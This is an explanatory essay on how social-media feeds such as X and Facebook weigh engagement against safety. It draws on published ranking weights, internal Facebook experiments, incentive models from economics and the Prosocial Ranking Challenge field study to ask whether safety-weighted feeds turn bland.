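Twitter, as X was then called, first published its engagement formula in 2023. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback, such as marking a post "not interested". It also welcomed the apparent absence of predictions about dwelling, or pausing on a post, because people can't help staring at trashy content. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* notes that the company never updated the 2023 code. X released the code of a new system in January 2026 and its weights in August, which Social Media Today listed in rounded form:

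| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting | −234 |

Dwelling is now part of the formula, with a weight of 0.004 per predicted second.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Some readers of the table missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 / 0.5). A 0.1% chance that a viewer will report a post lowers its score by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect.

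The negative weights reflect a viewer's own dislike of a post rather than the harm it does. Someone who enjoys insults aimed at a rival group is unlikely to report them, so the formula will hardly penalise those insults in that person's feed. X relies on separate systems to detect posts that break its rules, and it has not published all of these systems. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the parts that use its language model Grok to predict violations, to keep spammers and rule-breakers from evading them.

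The published weights also go out of date quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unverified reading of the code, the user Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a later release. The weight on a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty became weaker relative to likes, falling from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

Meta does not publish numerical weights for Facebook. It lists what it predicts and says which predictions lower a post's ranking, including the chance that the user will hide it, report it or react to it with anger. Like X, it gives less detail about how it identifies problematic content than about engagement, to prevent people from abusing the system. Users can adjust how strongly Facebook demotes problematic or low-quality posts in their own feeds through a setting called Reduce, which amounts to choosing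 their own λ.

Outsiders can therefore work out in some detail what X's feed rewards, and roughly what Facebook's rewards, but they can't calculate how much engagement either company gives up for safety.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos and reading articles. He cited research that interacting was better for well-being, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, uses internal documents to reconstruct what followed. It reports that Facebook also had a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people inside the company feared that users might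 eventually leave.

Facebook pursued both aims with one measure, which it called meaningful social interactions (MSI). A like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The invented example takes its weights for likes and comments from this points scale.

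The change did much of what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

Facebook's ranking system gave a furious comment as many points as an affectionate one. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while articles about animals and self-care struggled. He cited a post about things that white people say, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's data scientists shared his concern. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were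 "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Many users told the company in surveys that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Publishers and political parties also began to post angrier material.

The data scientists traced part of the problem to a term called downstream MSI, which ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that lowering this term for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

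Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was treating MSI as a constraint, so it would have rejected even a change that greatly reduced harm if that change moderately lowered MSI.

In 2018 every emoji reaction, including an angry one, earned a post five points. A predicted angry reaction now lowers a post's ranking. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content. However, Meta still lists the number of further comments a post will get if the user shares it among the predictions it uses most.

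Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a fair point about society, but the data scientists had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded angry and false posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, conceded that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and said the company had a team to find and reduce the damage.

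The tests of downstream MSI are the best evidence for the narrower claim, because they changed one term and measured the result. The other evidence is weaker. One Polish party, for example, estimated that the new ranking had raised its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, but a party has reasons to blame Facebook for its own tone.

### The "bad for the world" experiment

In 2020 Facebook tried adding a direct measure of harm. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", in which the company asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to rate a post as bad if it had reached many people.

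That finding alarmed some employees, but it doesn't prove that harmful posts are naturally more popular. If a feed already demotes posts that look harmful, the ones that still get through must be unusually engaging. Harm and reach would then be correlated among the posts people see, even if they were unrelated among all available posts.

The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often, and executives closely watched this measure, known as sessions. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and the team then tried a second version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left a greater number of objectionable posts in the feed, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and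 the company approved the second version.

A broad, weak demotion might reduce engagement less than a narrow, strong one. As an invented example, suppose each flagged post competes for its place with a harmless post that scores 1.0.

- A strong demotion covers five posts with scores of 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1. All five lose their places, and the feed loses 2.5 points of engagement, or 0.5 for each post replaced.
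- A weak demotion subtracts 0.2 from ten posts, two at each of those scores. Only the two posts that score 1.1 lose their places. The feed loses 0.2 points, or 0.1 for each post replaced.

The weak demotion replaces a harmful post only when a harmless one is nearly as engaging. It leaves the most popular harmful posts in place, and these may be the very ones the safety team wanted to move.

Roose and colleagues do not report how much sessions fell, so we cannot tell how many visits Facebook would have lost with the stronger version. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, said the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

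After the US presidential election in November 2020, Facebook temporarily raised the weight of its news publisher quality scores, which normally played a minor role in the feed. CNN and National Public Radio became more visible, and highly partisan pages became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for cleaning up the platform, said the company had never planned to make the changes permanent.

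Another proposal was to demote "hate bait", posts that break no rules but attract floods of hateful comments. Facebook did this only in groups, not on publishers' pages. Two people with knowledge of the discussions said this was because the change would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed that, saying that it could punish publishers for their followers' behaviour and that attackers could hurt a page by filling it with toxic comments. The second risk is real whatever the company's motive, because a penalty based on comments gives opponents a way to demote a post.

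### Retention instead of clicks

In both cases Facebook was protecting retention rather than clicks. Retention means that users keep coming back, which is mostly what platforms want, and they often measure it by the number of people who use the app each day. A click that disappoints someone does little for the platform if it makes that person less likely to return. Facebook put retention first in the 2018 change, when it accepted a fall in time spent and counted the rise in daily users as a success. In an internal training video, an employee explained that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

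YouTube made a similar choice in 2012, when it began ranking videos by watch time instead of clicks. Ranking by clicks had rewarded videos that people opened because of misleading titles and thumbnails and then abandoned. After the change, clicks fell at first, but retention later rose.

Platforms still put predicted actions in the formula because nobody can observe how much a single post contributes to retention. A platform can only estimate effects on retention by comparing large groups of users who have seen differently ranked feeds, often for months. It therefore ranks posts by actions it can predict within a fraction of a second, and uses the slower experiments to choose the weights for those actions. Engagement is a fairly good proxy for retention. When Meta gave some users chronological feeds for three months in 2020, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

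A standard formula from statistics gives the weight that a safety or quality score deserves if retention is the only goal. Put every score on the same scale, with a standard deviation of 1. Let a be the correlation between engagement and retention, b the correlation between the other score and retention, and c the correlation between engagement and the other score. The best linear prediction of retention gives the other score a weight of

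(b − ac) / (1 − c²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.4.

| Other score | Correlation with engagement (c) | Correlation with retention (b) | Best weight for retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | −0.3 | 0 | +0.13 |
| Harm, if harmful posts bring people back | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.09 |
| Harm, if they hardly do | +0.3 | +0.05 | −0.08 |

Quality should have a positive weight even though it has no simple correlation with retention. Among equally engaging posts, higher-quality ones do more to bring people back. The correlation hides this benefit because high-quality posts are less engaging on average.

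With these numbers, the best weight on harm changes sign when b is 0.12. If b is lower, a platform that optimises only for retention will demote harmful posts. If b is higher, it will promote them, because they bring people back more often than their engagement alone would predict.

Much of the conflict between engagement and quality therefore disappears over a longer period, as it did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Misleading headlines and copied posts get clicks but disappoint people, so removing them helps both users and the company. Insults and partisan attacks are different because some people enjoy them and return for more. The fall in sessions in the "bad for the world" experiment fits this, although the number of sessions in a short test is only a proxy for retention, and the fall might have reversed later.

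If it did not reverse, a platform would need another reason to keep a strong penalty. It might fear losing advertisers or attracting regulators, or its managers might believe that spreading such posts is wrong. Experiments can measure how much retention the platform would lose by acting on those reasons, but they cannot determine what λ should be.

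## What happens when safety is defined vaguely

A platform that has chosen a weight for safety still needs a safety score to multiply by that weight. Engagement scores are fairly easy to produce, because the platform records every click and can check its predictions against that record. It has no such record of harm. "Safety" could mean freedom from threats, false medical advice, distress or growing hostility between groups. If the platform hasn't decided which it means, the people who label its training data must decide.

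A poorly measured objective has less influence, even when its weight is high. In an invented example, engagement and safety are equally important, vary equally from post to post and are unrelated. A model's predictions have a correlation with the truth of 0.9 for engagement and 0.3 for safety. The best prediction stays close to the average when evidence is weak, so the safety predictions vary only a third as much as the engagement predictions.

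| Ranking | Correlation with true engagement | Correlation with true safety |
|---|---|---|
| True values, equal weights | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Predictions, equal weights | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Predictions, safety weight tripled | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Safety predictions alone | 0 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, safety hardly affects the ranking. Tripling its weight helps a little, but only 9% of the variation in the safety predictions (0.3 squared) reflects true safety, so a higher weight mostly amplifies the model's errors. If those errors are systematic, for example because the model misclassifies grim subjects as harmful, the higher weight pushes those subjects down the feed. A vaguely defined objective therefore tends to have little effect unless its weight is high, and then the system tends to optimise for something else.

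### Paying for the task that can be measured

Economists studied this problem in employees before anyone encountered it in feeds. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

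In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks. The employer sees only noisy measures of some of the results, not the effort itself, and pays a fixed wage plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. The model assumes that the worker dislikes risk and finds each extra unit of effort harder than the last. It also allows for workers who enjoy the work up to a point and so do some of it without any reward.

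The effect of a reward depends on whether the tasks compete, so that effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. In an invented example, a teacher puts effort t₁ into tested skills and t₂ into curiosity, at a personal cost of

½(t₁² + t₂²) + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂)

where the middle term represents the competition and the last term the satisfaction of teaching. On a fixed wage, the teacher puts 4 units of effort into each task. A reward of 3 for each unit of tested skills raises t₁ to 8 and lowers t₂ to 2. The reward has halved the effort spent on curiosity, although the school values curiosity as much as before.

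If the school can measure tested skills exactly but cannot measure curiosity at all, the best reward is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of effort on each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on curiosity falls for each extra unit of effort on tested skills, which is ½ in the example. If both tasks are worth 4 per unit, the best reward is 2. If curiosity is worth 8 instead, the best reward is zero, and above 8 the school should penalise good test results. Noise in the test scores shrinks the best reward further, because the worker needs compensation for the risk. If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and a larger reward is best.

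Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a builder whose work is worthless without some quality that can't be measured, such as attention to detail. If the builder cares only about total effort, not how it is divided, any reward for finishing on time draws all effort away from that quality. A fixed wage is then best, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

The model implies that a feed should give engagement less weight where safety is important and hard to measure. Some platforms do this. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, who co-wrote the workshop paper with Cunningham and others. Stray said that, like Facebook, two more platforms at the workshop had reduced the role of engagement in ranking some sensitive subjects, such as politics.

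The comparison between a teacher and a feed is limited, because a teacher on a fixed wage still teaches, while a ranking formula accounts for safety only through the terms its designers put in it. If engagement is the only term, halving its weight leaves the order of the posts unchanged. Lowering the weight helps only if the formula contains another term, such as a quality score or a preference for recent posts.

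### Attributes left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective omits some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but all of them draw on a shared resource, so the system cannot raise every one without limit. The system keeps improving its objective for as long as it can.

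If the system settles into a stable state, every attribute that its objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it further and use the freed resource for something the objective includes.

The paper illustrates the model with a feed whose designers value four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality because the other two are harder to measure. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point.

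| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest total value | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the feed begins with very little revenue. After the midpoint, the losses outweigh each gain in the objective, and the last step adds 0.14 to the objective but takes 2 from diversity and well-being.

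In this example the damage stops at zero, because the square of a negative number also uses up the resource. The paper's main theorem instead assumes that lowering an attribute always frees more of the resource. Total value then eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and a large enough change in any direction must be impossible or undesirable. The second condition typically holds when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or uses more of the resource than the last.

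These assumptions describe an optimiser that nobody interrupts. Real platforms change their weights often, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such changes can prevent the loss. In their method, the person keeps updating the objective so that it rewards the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the table, those are revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5. Every attribute then adds the same value, and the person stops the system. The guarantee requires a system that wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. Another remedy is to forbid the system from affecting the omitted attributes, but that is difficult if nobody has listed them.

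When safety is defined vaguely, the training objective covers only part of it. For example, an objective that measures safety with an insult classifier penalises insults but not polite contempt. If polite contempt is just as engaging, a feed optimised for both engagement and safety can show it instead of insults, and its safety score will improve.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Several works connect this law to AI. One of them, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), relates the difficulty of specifying a system's reward to research on the law and to the economics of employers and workers.

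The two models show how the law can hold without cheating. The teacher's students do have better basic skills, and the feed does earn more revenue. The measures stay accurate, but they no longer indicate whether the whole is going well, because the improvement makes something unmeasured worse.

Cheating makes the measure itself inaccurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Similarly, people can misspell a slur online so that a classifier misses it.

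The law is a poor reason to avoid measurement. In the feed example, the objective and the total value rise together for the first half of the path, and the trouble comes from continuing to optimise the same objective after that.

### What a classifier adds

A classifier makes part of safety measurable but adds its own errors. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 90% of those (90 posts) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (495 posts).

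| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 85% of the flagged posts are harmless, because harmless posts are much more common than harmful ones. If the false flag rate fell from 5% to 1%, slightly more than half of the flagged posts would still be harmless.

The classifier is still informative. A flagged post is about 15 times as likely to be harmful as a post picked at random, which may justify demoting it slightly. But removing every flagged post would delete 5.5 harmless posts for each harmful one.

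The result also depends on the definition of harm, so if the company never settles on one, it can quote whichever figure sounds better. Suppose it decides that upsetting posts count as harmful, which adds 900 posts to the original 100. The classifier had already flagged 200 of those 900, which were mistakes under the old definition. Without any change to the classifier or the posts, about half of the flags are now correct, up from 15%, but the classifier catches only 29% of harmful posts, down from 90%.

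Test results may not show what a classifier has learned. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) planned to use a classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to promote nuanced comments. In tests it had an AUC of 0.88, similar to that of the classifiers for curiosity and reasoning. In use it mostly responded to comment length, so the researchers dropped it. They also dropped classifiers for profanity, sexual content and flirtation because these too often flagged constructive comments.

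### Five rankers on three platforms

The same project is the largest public test of a feed that pursues a social goal of this kind. From September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election, Stray and colleagues changed volunteers' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the top posts in each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, add or remove posts before the page appeared. The researchers randomly assigned the 9,386 participants to a control group with unchanged feeds or to one of five rankers. Several of the rankers used bridging, which means favouring content that people on opposing sides value or that builds understanding between them.

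- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and demoted posts and comments that contained insults, threats, fearmongering or moral outrage.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
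- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that went against political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers also asked about recent experiences on each platform and recorded active time. In the table, polarisation and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and † marks effects that are significant at the 5% level.

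| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
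| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

A fall of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40. The researchers compare this with the gap's growth of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades, so the change offsets about two and a half years of that growth.

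The evidence for this effect is moderate. All five estimates are in the same direction, but the study had ten main outcomes, and the overall result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. On the other hand, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The effect might be larger if a platform changed every user's feed, particularly if people began to write different posts.

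The combined figures for time need more caution because they may not describe all five rankers. On every platform, they almost exactly match the figures for the two bridging rankers alone. A simple average of all five gives a rise of 0.13 minutes on X, while the combined figure is 0.32.

The feeds became slightly safer if safety means less hostility between parties, but slightly less safe if it means fewer bad experiences, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The experience index included whether people had seen content that was "bad for the world", the phrase Facebook used in its own experiment. The study found no overall effect on support for political violence, well-being, empathy for the other party or knowledge of the news.

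The definition of bridging may also have affected how long people spent on X. Bridging meant a constructive tone in Uprank Bridging and appeal to both parties in Diverse Approval. Time on X rose slightly, though not significantly, with Uprank Bridging and fell by half a minute with Diverse Approval. But the rankers also worked differently, because Diverse Approval replaced posts with new ones and Uprank Bridging only reordered existing ones. Either difference could explain the different effects on time.

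### Adding a penalty on toxicity

The two rankers that used Jigsaw's classifiers offer a cleaner comparison, because they differed only in their weights. Uprank Bridging ranked posts by their average score for six constructive traits. The other version ranked them by

bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

where "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, and "toxicity" covers general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

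In an invented example, a woman writes an angry account of how a hospital turned her mother away. It scores 0.5 for bridging because it is personal and compassionate, 0.6 for persuasion because of its outrage, and 0.2 for toxicity. A friendly question about gardening scores 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. The hospital story ranks first on bridging alone, by 0.5 to 0.3. With the penalty, the gardening question wins by 0.25 to 0.10. (The next section considers whether such penalties make feeds bland.)

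Polarisation fell by 0.042 standard deviations with the penalty and by 0.015 without it. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but Stray and colleagues found that the two versions were not statistically distinguishable. Each estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so chance could easily explain the difference of 0.027, and the results don't establish that the penalty caused most of the fall.

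The experiment also cannot show whether bridging and the penalty interact, in the sense used in the first section, because it did not include a ranker that only demoted toxic posts.

Stray and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment on X in which Piccardi and colleagues came closer to testing demotion by itself, using a browser extension to demote posts they expected to be polarising. After ten days, the gap in warmth between the parties had narrowed by 2.1 points, compared with 1.5 in the six-month study. The similar result is encouraging, but the experiment was too short to show whether the effect would last.

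The ranker with the toxicity penalty increased time on X by 0.48 minutes, compared with 0.15 for the one without it. A platform might have expected the penalty to reduce time spent, because a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2022), which hid toxic posts from users, provided causal evidence that such posts attract engagement. The results may differ because the experiment only removed posts, whereas the ranker also moved constructive posts up, but neither study tests that explanation.

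### Asking users

A platform can rely less on classifiers by asking people about the posts they see, as Facebook did in its "bad for the world" experiment. In the interview with Hendrix, Stray explained that a click doesn't show what someone thought of an article after reading it. A model trained on survey answers can predict those answers, and the ranking formula can use the predictions in the same way as predicted clicks.

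Writing the survey question is another way of defining the objective. Some platforms ask whether people want to see more or fewer of a certain kind of post. YouTube asks whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading. A sober war report might rate well as "informative" and badly as "inspiring", so the choice of question could decide whether it appears in the feed.

Surveys can also detect effects that engagement metrics miss. Milli and colleagues (2025), whose work Stray and colleagues summarise, found that Twitter users felt angry or sad when they viewed political posts recommended by the platform. Measured only by clicks and replies, those posts could have counted as successes. But an unpleasant feeling doesn't prove that a post was bad for the reader, since accurate news about a war may cause the same feeling.

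The main practical obstacle is the amount and quality of the data, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the barriers to using such signals more widely. Few people volunteer their preferences, and Stray said only 1% or 2% of users change the settings that control their feeds. More people click the small cross that removes a post on Facebook or Instagram. These clicks are closely related to survey answers and cost much less to collect, so they can serve as a proxy. But like all proxies, they can mislead, because someone might remove a post that is true but unwelcome.

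Survey answers about experience are easier to influence than answers about attitudes, an observation Stray and colleagues take from the 2025 journal version of the workshop paper, *Ranking by engagement and non-engagement signals*. This makes questions about experience convenient for tuning a feed. But a team that relied on them alone would probably have rejected Add News, which had the worst effect on experience and the largest estimated reduction in polarisation.

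### Could a platform have both?

Stray and colleagues argue that we cannot assume every platform is on the Pareto front between what is good for society and what is good for business. If X's own ranking had already maximised the time people spend there, no other ranking could have increased it. A ranker that increases time spent and reduces polarisation is better than the existing feed on both measures.

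The best candidate is Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which did both and had no significant effect on people's reported experience. This approach could quite plausibly improve X's feed. Predicted actions are only proxies for time spent or retention, so a feed ranked by them may not be the best one even for the platform's business.

However, the experiment does not establish this for X, because it changed all three platforms at once and measured polarisation for each person, not for each platform. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week beforehand, polarisation still fell by 0.027 standard deviations, but the increase in time on X disappeared. The two benefits may therefore have come from different people, or from changes to different feeds.

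X may also have gained time at the expense of Facebook and Reddit. Total time across the three platforms fell by about 0.19 minutes a day, although this was not statistically significant at the 5% level. If people moved to X because the other two had become less engaging, X would not gain as much time by changing its ranking alone.

Minutes on a desktop computer are a rough proxy for business success. The study did not measure advertising revenue, and six months is short compared with the two years Facebook needed to see the benefit of its quality scores. On Facebook, four of the five rankers lowered the estimated time people spent, which looks like an ordinary trade-off. Testing the claim about X would require an experiment that changed only X's feed, on phones as well as computers, and tracked both polarisation and retention.

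## Whether safety-weighted feeds converge on bland content

A feed can become less hostile by showing fewer posts on subjects people feel strongly about. Critics of safety ranking fear that feeds will drift towards pets, recipes and cheerful announcements as platforms give safety more weight. Testing this hypothesis requires a measurable definition of blandness.

### Measuring blandness

Three quantities cover most of what people mean by a bland feed:

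- **Emotional intensity** is the average strength of feeling in the posts, as rated by people or a classifier on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Contested topics** are the share of posts on subjects over which large groups disagree.
- **Variety** is the effective number of topics, 1/Σp², where p is each topic's share of the feed. Four equally common topics give 4. If one topic takes up 70% of the feed and three others 10% each, the result is 1.9.

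A feed is bland if all three measures are low. Feeds converge on bland content if all three measures fall as the safety weight rises. The three feeds below are invented.

| Feed | Intensity | Contested topics | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% politics, 10% each of pets, food and travel | 0.8 | 70% | 1.9 |
| 25% each of pets, food, sport and travel | 0.2 | 0% | 4.0 |
| 85% pets, 5% each of food, sport and travel | 0.2 | 0% | 1.4 |

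Only the last feed is bland on all three measures. The first is monotonous but heated, and the second is calm but varied. A study that measures only one of these quantities can therefore support only part of the hypothesis. (The next section covers a similar worry about sameness in chatbot answers.)

### Demoting serious posts along with abuse

In the earlier example of the photo, the war report and the insult, increasing the safety penalty demoted the report before the insult. The same could happen across a whole feed if the harm score rises with intensity or controversy, because serious reporting is often both intense and controversial.

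Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed has 100 posts. Ten are abusive, with an intensity of 0.9, ten are serious reports at 0.8, and the other 80 are everyday posts at 0.3. The average intensity is 0.41. A classifier that partly mistakes intensity for harm removes all the abuse and five of the reports, and the average falls to 0.33. A perfect classifier would have removed only the abuse, and the average would still have fallen to 0.36. About two thirds of the drop comes from removing the abuse. A drop in average intensity is therefore weak evidence that a feed has become bland, unless we also know what happened to the harmless posts.

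The nearest measurement of this mechanism is in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), which reports how removing toxic tweets changes the mix of subjects on Twitter. The shift was about 20% of the largest shift that removing tweets could cause, and topics related to the Black Lives Matter movement were among the most heavily affected. Excluding tweets with insults from the analysis hardly changed the result.

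This supports the claim that toxicity filters affect some subjects much more than others. But changing the mix of topics can increase variety as well as reduce it. In the first invented feed, cutting the politics posts from 70 to 10 would raise the effective number of topics from 1.9 to 4. The study is also about removal rather than demotion, and a demoted post can still reach people who scroll far enough.

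### Winning everyone's approval

A second mechanism applies when a post has to please several groups to rank well. Suppose that 90% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's approve of a post about immigration, while 60% of each party's supporters approve of a photo of a dog. The two posts tie on average approval. If the feed ranks posts by their approval in the less favourable group, the dog photo ranks higher, with 60% against 30%.

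Feeds become blander when each post must be acceptable to more groups. If a political post has a 90% chance of being acceptable to any one group, and the groups judge independently, it has an 81% chance of being acceptable to two groups but only a 35% chance of being acceptable to ten. A dog photo with a 99% chance for each group has a 90% chance of being acceptable to all ten.

A platform can keep contested topics in its feed by comparing political posts only with each other. Stray and colleagues' Diverse Approval ranker replaced political posts only with other political posts, and added more when they made up less than 15% of the feed. The posts that win approval might still treat those topics blandly, though. The researchers also did not systematically validate the classifier they used to predict which posts would appeal to both parties.

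### Creators who tone down their posts

The first two mechanisms select from posts that already exist. In the third, creators learn what the feed rewards and change what they make. As an invented example, let a post's reach depend on its intensity i:

reach = i − λi²

More intense content attracts more attention, but the safety penalty grows faster than intensity does. At intensity i and safety weight λ, reach changes with intensity at a rate of 1 − 2λi. Reach therefore peaks at i = 1/(2λ), which is the creator's best choice. As λ rises from 0.5 to 2, the best intensity falls from 1 to 0.25.

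For any given λ, every creator who faces this formula chooses the same intensity. They match because they share the formula, and the penalty only determines how heated or mild they all are. To see how the penalty affects differences between creators, suppose a second creator gains only half as much attention from intensity, so that their reach is 0.5i − λi².

| Penalty λ | First creator's best intensity | Second creator's best intensity | Difference |
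|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A higher penalty now makes posts milder and more alike, although the first creator's posts remain twice as intense as the second's. This result depends on the harm score rising with intensity. If the score measured only insults, creators could drop the insults and stay as passionate as before.

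### Competition for attention

In that formula, one creator's reach does not depend on what the others do. In a real feed, posts compete for limited attention, so a creator may gain by being different. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, analysed this competition as a game. Each creator chooses what kind of content to make, and the platform gives each post a score that estimates how well it suits a particular user. The chance that the user sees the post is proportional to

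exp(score / τ)

The temperature τ controls how random the recommendations are. When τ is close to zero, users see almost only their best match, and when it is high, all posts are about equally likely to be shown.

Suppose that half of an audience wants sport and the other half wants cookery. A specialised post scores 1 with its own half and 0 with the other. A post that mixes both subjects equally scores 0.71 with everyone, because the model gives all posts the same overall strength. If all ten creators mix the subjects, each gets 10% of the attention. If one specialises while the other nine mix, the specialist's share rises to 34% at τ = 0.1 but falls to 9% at τ = 1. Specialising increases a creator's share only when the platform reliably shows the specialised post to the people who want it.

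Hron and colleagues prove that when recommendations are random enough, it is close to optimal for all creators to make the same content, aimed at the average user. Less randomness encourages creators to specialise. The researchers also find this pattern in simulations based on data about people's tastes in films and music. The result is surprising because platforms often add randomness to give unfamiliar posts a chance.

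The temperature is not a safety weight, so these results do not directly support the hypothesis. However, a safety or quality score that is the same for every viewer could have a similar effect. In the model, uniform content appears at lower temperatures when users' tastes are more alike, and adding the same score to everyone's ranking makes the ranking criteria more alike across users. This extrapolates from a model with strong assumptions, namely that content creators are equally skilled, know what users want and fully control how the platform scores their posts.

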